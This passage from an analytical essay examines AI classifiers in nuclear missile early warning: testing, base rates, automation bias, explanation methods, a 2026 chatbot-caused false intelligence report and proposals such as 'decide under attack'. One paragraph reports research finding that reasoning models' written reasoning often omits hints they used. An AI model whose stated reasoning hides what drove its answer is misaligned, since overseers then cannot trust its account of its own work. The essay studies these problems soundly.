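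Showing that people supply such a factor would take about 3,000 realistic exercises without a mistaken launch order. Designers can't easily make up the difference with more software either. ONR tells inspectors to be wary when an operator multiplies the small contributions of several low-grade computer systems. When the most important safety functions need two different systems and one is computer-based, ONR expects the other to work without a computer.

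Machine learning makes the calculation even harder. According to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), the consequences of an AI failure may in some applications be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify. MeriTalk quotes the regulators as writing that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component." That is fair for a first-ever mass attack, but it seems too sweeping for familiar inputs, since developers can count how often a classifier fails on tracks like those in their logs.

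A rival government would have even less evidence. Saltini and Pan complain that there is no simple way to verify a pledge of human control, but the same is true of their limit. Operators of many similar reactors can pool their records of failed pumps and valves, whereas each nuclear power has its own warning system and keeps most of its faults secret. The United States and China could exchange methods of calculation, as Saltini and Pan suggest, but neither could check the numbers the other used.

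Saltini and Pan concede that governments may find it impossible to quantify the risk with confidence, but think that trying would still expose the weakness of existing promises. An agency could also use the tree to compare the risk with and without a proposed classifier, under both favourable and unfavourable assumptions. If the classifier raised the risk under nearly all of these assumptions, the agency would have good reason to reject it, even without trusting any of the absolute figures.

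### Tests that developers can run

Testing on held-out missile types is the best available check on how a classifier handles a new weapon. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, so the classifier has already learned from other launches of every missile type in the test. Instead, they can remove all launches of one type, train on the rest, test on the missing type, and repeat this for each type. If the classifier finds 99 percent of missiles in the random test but only 80 percent of those from held-out types, 80 percent is the better estimate for a new type. The number of types limits what this method can prove. If a classifier passes on all of 12 types, it could still fail on up to 22 percent of new types, and that estimate might not cover a radically new design. Developers can hold out seasons, regions or whole satellites in the same way.

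Before putthe new classifier into use, the agency can run it alongside the old system on the same live data and record its classifications without showing them to the operators. Reviewers later examine every track on which the two systems disagreed, preferably without knowing which system gave which classification. One month of this, with about 6,500 false tracks, would be enough to measure an 80 percent reduction in false alarms to within about one percentage point, if the tracks were independent. The same month would contain only about five real events, which is too few to measure the miss rate well. Even if the classifier caught all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45 percent.

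Silent running also can't reveal a launch that both systems missed. Public records of space launches would help, because they list real rockets independently of the warning system. The period should include at least one spring and one autumn equinox, when the sunlight is most like it was during the 1983 Soviet alarm. Testing could start with regional warning, which gives a classifier many more real missiles in a year than strategic warning does. Hruby and Miller recommend a similar order for AI in nuclear communications, with lower-risk military uses first.

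Replaying past false alarms tests a classifier for particular weaknesses. Developers would feed it the moon echoes from Thule, the falling rocket body from Mount Hebo and the sunlit clouds of 1983, all of which must be kept out of its training data. If the original recordings no longer exist, or come from sensors unlike today's, developers would have to reconstruct them, and the reconstructions might not match what a real sensor would record. They should also include real launches that look similar, to count missed launches as well as false alarms. Further trials could use deliberately faked signals, or let the classifier decline to judge an event unlike anything in its training data.

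A replay can expose a fault in a classifier, but passing one shows only that the classifier can handle a few cases that were already known. In the NORAD alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors had detected nothing, so replaying sensor data would not be enough. Engineers would have to send simulated attack data and corrupted messages through the whole chain, from the computers to the command posts' displays. They should do this on separate equipment to avoid repeating the 1979 alarm.

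## Judging what an alarm means to those who receive it

Testing can show how often a system errs, but a leader who receives a warning needs to know how likely that warning is to be real. That likelihood depends heavily on the base rate of real attacks, which no test of the system can measure.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a nuclear attack happens once in 10,000 years, the system never misses one, and leaders also receive one false warning a year. Over 10,000 years, they would receive 10,000 false warnings and one real one. If better software cut false warnings by 80 percent, they would receive 2,000 false ones. About one warning in 2,000 would then be real, instead of one in 10,000, and a leader who disbelieved every warning would still nearly always be right.

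The attack rate is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. With one attack a century, about one warning in 100 would be real before the cut and one in 21 after it. A warning would be as likely to be real as false only if false warnings were as rare as attacks.

If the odds that a warning is real are one in 2,000, the people who receive it can disbelieve it and still have good reason to ask the radar sites to look again, which takes almost no effort. Launching missiles would require much stronger evidence, because nobody can recall them.

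In a crisis, leaders ask how likely an attack is today instead of assuming a rate of one in 10,000 years. The same calculation can be done by the day, because one false warning a year is a chance of about one in 365 on any given day.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that a warning is real, with one false warning a year | The same, after an 80% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3.65 million (one attack in 10,000 years) | 0.01% | 0.05% |
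| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 95% |

In the third row, a leader should think a warning from the old system is probably false and one from the new system is probably real. Better software therefore changes what the leader should conclude mainly in a crisis, when the base rate is someone's estimate and may be badly wrong. If the leader assumes a base rate of one in 1,000 but the true rate is one in 100,000, the new system's warning will seem 65 percent likely to be real when the correct figure is 2 percent.

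False warnings may also become more common in a crisis, because both sides move forces, hold exercises and test missiles. If false warnings became ten times as common, the figures in the third row would drop to about 4 percent and 15 percent.

Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built to estimate the danger of attack. It tracked the balance of forces and was meant to show leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted the leaders' existing fears. The program's results then reinforced those fears, which peaked in 1983 during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Petrov's alarm came the same year, and a leader who trusted VRYAN would have assumed a much higher base rate of attack when judging any satellite warning.

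Something similar may have happened at sea in December 2024. Yemen's Houthi forces were firing drones and cruise missiles at an American carrier group when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own jets. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile like others fired at the group. The Navy's investigators found a series of problems, so expecting more missiles was at most one cause. But when real missiles are in the air, it is reasonable to expect another, and misidentifying a friendly aircraft is more dangerous.

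### What an operator can inspect

An operator judges an alarm partly by looking at what produced it, which is easy with a fixed threshold. In the earlier brightness example, an alarm might mean that a spot read 2.4 when the threshold was 2.0. The operator can see that the reading only just passed, check the sensor's settings, look at the image and work out where the sun was. The operator also knows that a reading below 2.0 would not have triggered the alarm.

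A classifier that weighs 40 features might instead show a score of 0.93. Even if the display includes the features, the operator can't work out by hand how they produced the score, because the software combined them in thousands of small steps. The operator also can't easily tell which change would have prevented the alarm.

A classifier's score is easy to misread as the probability that a track is real. In NASA's meteor classifier, the score was the share of decision trees that voted for a meteor, which is not a probability. Developers can adjust scores so that 93 percent of the tracks scoring 0.93 are real, but this holds only for the mix of real and false tracks they used. If half of those tracks were real missiles, a score of 0.93 means that the evidence favours a missile by about 13 to 1. In live use, with 1,200 false tracks for every real event, a track with that score has only about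 a 1 percent chance of being real. Anyone who buys software that attaches confidence scores to its alerts, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants to do, has to ask whether the operator will see the 93 percent or the 1 percent.

Explanation methods are meant to show which features mattered. A simple method replaces one feature with a typical value and runs the classifier again. If substituting an average speed lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.55, speed contributed 0.38. This is unreliable when features overlap. If brightness and total energy carry nearly the same information, replacing either alone may leave the score at 0.93, and the operator would conclude that neither mattered. Shapley values, a more elaborate method, average a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. This handles overlap better but takes more computing, and some of the combinations could never occur in a real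 track. Other methods find the most similar past tracks, or the smallest change that would reverse the classification.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture a network relied on. They replaced the network's learned values with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. Some methods passed the test, but several still highlighted nearly the same parts of the picture, so their highlights could not have reflected what the network had learned.

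The reasoning that language models write out in ordinary sentences can omit information they used, even though it looks like a better explanation. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old. Missile-track classifiers are usually a different kind of software, so the result matters more for systems that would summarise intelligence reports alongside sensor data.

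Even an accurate explanation may not help with the false alarms that matter most. If sun glint has the brightness, speed and steadiness of a missile, the explanation will list those features as the reasons for the alarm, and the operator will find them convincing. To discover the mistake, the operator needs information that the classifier didn't have.

Research on how explanations affect people supports the same conclusion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they push users to check the software's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

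### Showing the measurement

Horowitz and colleagues propose a simpler measure, which is to change the words on the screen. In 1983 Petrov's system sounded a siren, flashed "launch" and "missile strike" on a red panel, and reported the highest level of confidence. The satellite had measured only a flash of infrared light. They argue that a display reading "flash" would reduce automation bias. The drawback is that the operator would have to infer a launch from the flash, with perhaps only a minute or two to do it.

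Petrov later put the odds that the strike was real at 50-50. By the calculation above, that estimate is right only if an attack that day was as likely as a false alarm. US-Soviet relations were very bad in the autumn of 1983, but Petrov, though famous for his scepticism, was probably still far too inclined to believe the alarm.

A classifier makes the proposal harder to carry out because its output is a conclusion rather than a measurement. A designer could still follow the proposal by putting the main measurements before the score, for example "bright moving source, one satellite, no radar data yet, close to predicted sun reflection". Choosing which five of 40 features to display is itself a judgement, though, and operators couldn't use a display of all 40 in two minutes. It also seems sensible to show the score last or only on request, so that operators form their own view first, but this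 may not work on a busy shift.

### How people respond to advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer, and the person could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing.

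People switched in 23 percent of the rounds that offered advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching was 19 percent for people least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those moderately familiar, and 22 percent for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than those who know nothing or a lot. People also switched more when the task was harder.

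Switching was sometimes correct, since the advice was right about half the time. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer.

Military training may help. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time and the public 11.6 percent. A summary table in the same paper gives 14 and 23 percent, so the ratio between the groups is more reliable than the rates. The cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between them. In the easier rounds, the public followed wrong advice from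 the AI in 9 percent of trials.

The paper's conclusion that cadets have better-calibrated trust may be right, but the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public. People who can do a task themselves have less use for advice. For missile warning, this suggests keeping operators good at reading raw sensor data, even after software does most of that work.

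Both experiments differ from a warning centre in an important way, because their adviser was wrong half the time and warning software is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. More accurate software could therefore make operators worse at catching its errors.

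Crews have caused accidents both by trusting automated systems too much and by overriding them. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after accepting wrong identifications from their automated system. Army investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question". In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system.

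### When false alarms become rarer

Operators who hear many false alarms start to ignore them. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about 90 percent of subjects responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were real. If three-quarters of the alarms were real, these subjects responded to about three-quarters of all alarms. An operator who did this with one real event per 1,200 false tracks would ignore nearly every alarm, including those caused by real missiles.

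Professionals with a lot at stake don't always behave this way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied operational conflict alerts in American air traffic control, nearly half of which were false, and found little sign that controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored the true ones. Controllers can usually see both aircraft on the screen and check for themselves, and an operator with access to the raw data could do the same.

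People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired of alarms. Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. In a breast-cancer screening study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers that the researchers had slipped into their normal work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent when half the cases were cancers.

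An 80 percent cut in false tracks would raise the share of real events on a warning operator's screen from about one in 1,200 to one in 240, but real events would still be rarer than the tools in the hardest version of Wolfe's experiment. The comparison is not exact, because warning software marks each track and the operator doesn't have to search for it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could take back an answer they had just given, because many of the misses came from answering "no" too quickly out of habit. A warning console could likewise give operators a few seconds to take back the dismissal of a track.

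Supporters of machine learning have a good argument that fewer false tracks would mean less fatigue and more time to check the rest. With 1,300 false tracks a month instead of 6,500, an operator could spend five minutes on each instead of one without working longer in total. But Falcone and his co-authors describe a hypothetical operator at Buckley who has less than two minutes to report, so most of the extra time would come between alarms, when operators could rest, train and review old tracks.

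A warning centre could also give its operators practice alarms by adding simulated missiles to their displays, and would learn how often they miss them. Airport security agencies do this with pictures of fake weapons, which they insert into X-ray images so that screeners see weapons more often. But simulated missiles on a live display caused the alarm of November 1979, so the software would have to prevent a simulated track from being released beyond the operator's own screen.

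### The report on the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed people who knew of the episode.

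Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is one person's opinion, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

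This was intelligence analysis with no satellite or radar involved, and a chatbot that interprets documents makes different errors from a classifier that sorts missile tracks. The case therefore can't show how often such a classifier would be wrong, but it is useful evidence about how people treat the output they receive. The familiar format apparently made readers treat the chatbot's guess as an ordinary finding, the opposite effect from a display that reads "flash". Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that people were supervising throughout. They caught the error by going back to the source material, and they had time to do so because the case involved a ship at sea, whereas a missile in flight might not allow it.

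The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI in conventional and intelligence systems outside the nuclear chain could give leaders false confidence in what they know. A mistaken report that an enemy is preparing to attack might lead a president to put the daily chance of an attack at one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. If a false missile warning arrived that week, it would look 65 percent likely to be real instead of 2 percent, even though the warning software was performing as well as usual.

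### From false warnings to war

The yearly risk of a war started by a false warning is the number of false warnings that reach leaders each year multiplied by the chance that leaders act on any given one. If there is one false warning a year and leaders would act on one in 100,000, the risk is one mistaken war in 100,000 years. Cutting false warnings by 80 percent reduces it to one in 500,000 years. But if leaders trust the better system more and become five times as likely to act on a warning, the risk returns to one in 100,000 years. Leaders would cancel out a 50 percent cut by becoming twice as likely to act, and a 95 percent cut by becoming 20 times as likely.

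In the peacetime calculation, the chance that a warning is real rises fivefold, from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. If leaders became more willing to act in proportion to that chance, as Bliss's subjects did with their alarms, they would exactly cancel the benefit without making any error of reasoning.

A real president seems more likely to refuse to launch below some high level of confidence. In peacetime, neither system's warnings would come near that level, so neither would lead to a mistaken launch. In a severe crisis, the better system can make a mistaken launch more likely. In the last row of the table, a warning is 78 percent likely to be real if it comes from the old system and 95 percent likely if it comes from the better one. A president who would launch only if at least 90 percent sure would therefore launch on a warning from the better system but not on one from the old system.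 In a ten-day crisis, the better system has about a 0.5 percent chance of producing a false warning, and the president would act on it. The old system would produce more false warnings, but the president would not launch on them.

Nobody has measured how much a warning system's better record would change what leaders do. The nearest evidence comes from the cadets, who were nearly twice as likely to switch when they thought the adviser was well tested. If leaders likewise became 1.85 times as likely to act on a warning, an 80 percent cut in false warnings would still reduce the risk of war by 63 percent. Students identifying aircraft for a little course credit are a very weak guide to a president facing nuclear war, but the figure suggests that greater trust in warnings would not necessarily cancel the whole benefit of having fewer false ones.

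In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. He suggests that in missile warning, a small trust gap, in which people doubt an algorithm that works well, could guard against automation bias. In the example above, a president who treated the 95 percent as 85 would have waited. But if leaders doubted the software too much, they might ignore it when it had correctly identified a false warning.

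### Does better warning buy time?

Horowitz also describes the main hope for faster warning, which is that software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, making a hasty launch on a false warning less likely. The opposing fear he describes is that leaders who expect war to move at machine speed may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before any warhead has landed, or give commanders advance authority to fire.

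In the United States, software could save little time in assessing an alarm. Planners left 25 minutes for everything before the launch sequence, and the operator at Buckley takes less than two of them, so even an instant assessment would give the president less than two more minutes. Earlier detection would also help, but confirmation would still have to wait for the radar. A clearer warning would probably help more, because a president who didn't have to spend ten minutes asking whether the satellites were working could spend that time on the decision.

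Rivals may see the same improvement differently. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a November 2026 New York Times report on more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could let the United States shorten its nuclear decision time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

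The estimate is hard to accept as a forecast of American practice, because a decision within 90 seconds of a long-range missile's launch would come before radar could confirm the attack. The researchers may have meant an American decision to strike first, which needs no warning. The estimate matters more as evidence of what Chinese officers fear. China has about 620 warheads, and its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving an American first strike. A Chinese commander who believed the estimate would have a reason to prepare to launch faster, and would then have less time to discover that a warning was false. Better American software could therefore raise the risk of a mistaken Chinese launch.

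How vulnerable a country feels is central to Horowitz's argument. States confident that they could retaliate after an attack have little reason to take risks with automation, and less confident states have more. The Soviet system called Perimeter is an odd example. By most accounts, once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it used sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it then lost contact with the military command for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on whether it ever went into full service. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former Soviet officers said it was meant to relieve their own leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning, since retaliation would follow even if they were killed. Perimeter gave leaders more time by making early warning less important, but it also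 meant that a machine could transfer launch authority by mistake.

Falcone and colleagues want to take the same pressure off an American president without such a machine. They propose "decide under attack", an idea they credit to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a retaliation that forces would carry out later. The order might include submarines and land-based missiles but leave bombers on the ground, to look less threatening. The president would cancel the order if no warheads landed, but it would stand if the attack was real and killed the president.

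They argue that the United States could still retaliate after the delay. Simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggest that hundreds of American land-based missiles would survive a first strike, and submarines at sea are harder to find. The delay would also make a faked warning less useful to a terrorist group or a hostile state that wanted to provoke a launch.

This could reduce the risk far more than better software. Suppose, for illustration, that a president who ordered retaliation on a false warning failed to cancel it in time once in 100 cases. The chance of a mistaken war would fall by 99 percent, compared with 80 percent for the classifier if leaders' behaviour did not change. The two would also work well together, because leaders' greater trust in the warning would do less harm if they could still withdraw an order.

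The figure depends on working communications. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might fake a warning on several systems at once, wait for the order and then cut the president off from the forces. They reply that a false attack destroys nothing, so there would still be other ways to send the cancellation. But in November 1961 one overheated motor cut every line between SAC and NORAD, without any attacker. A president might also order retaliation more readily if it seemed reversible, and a rival who detected American forces preparing to fire could not tell that the order was provisional.
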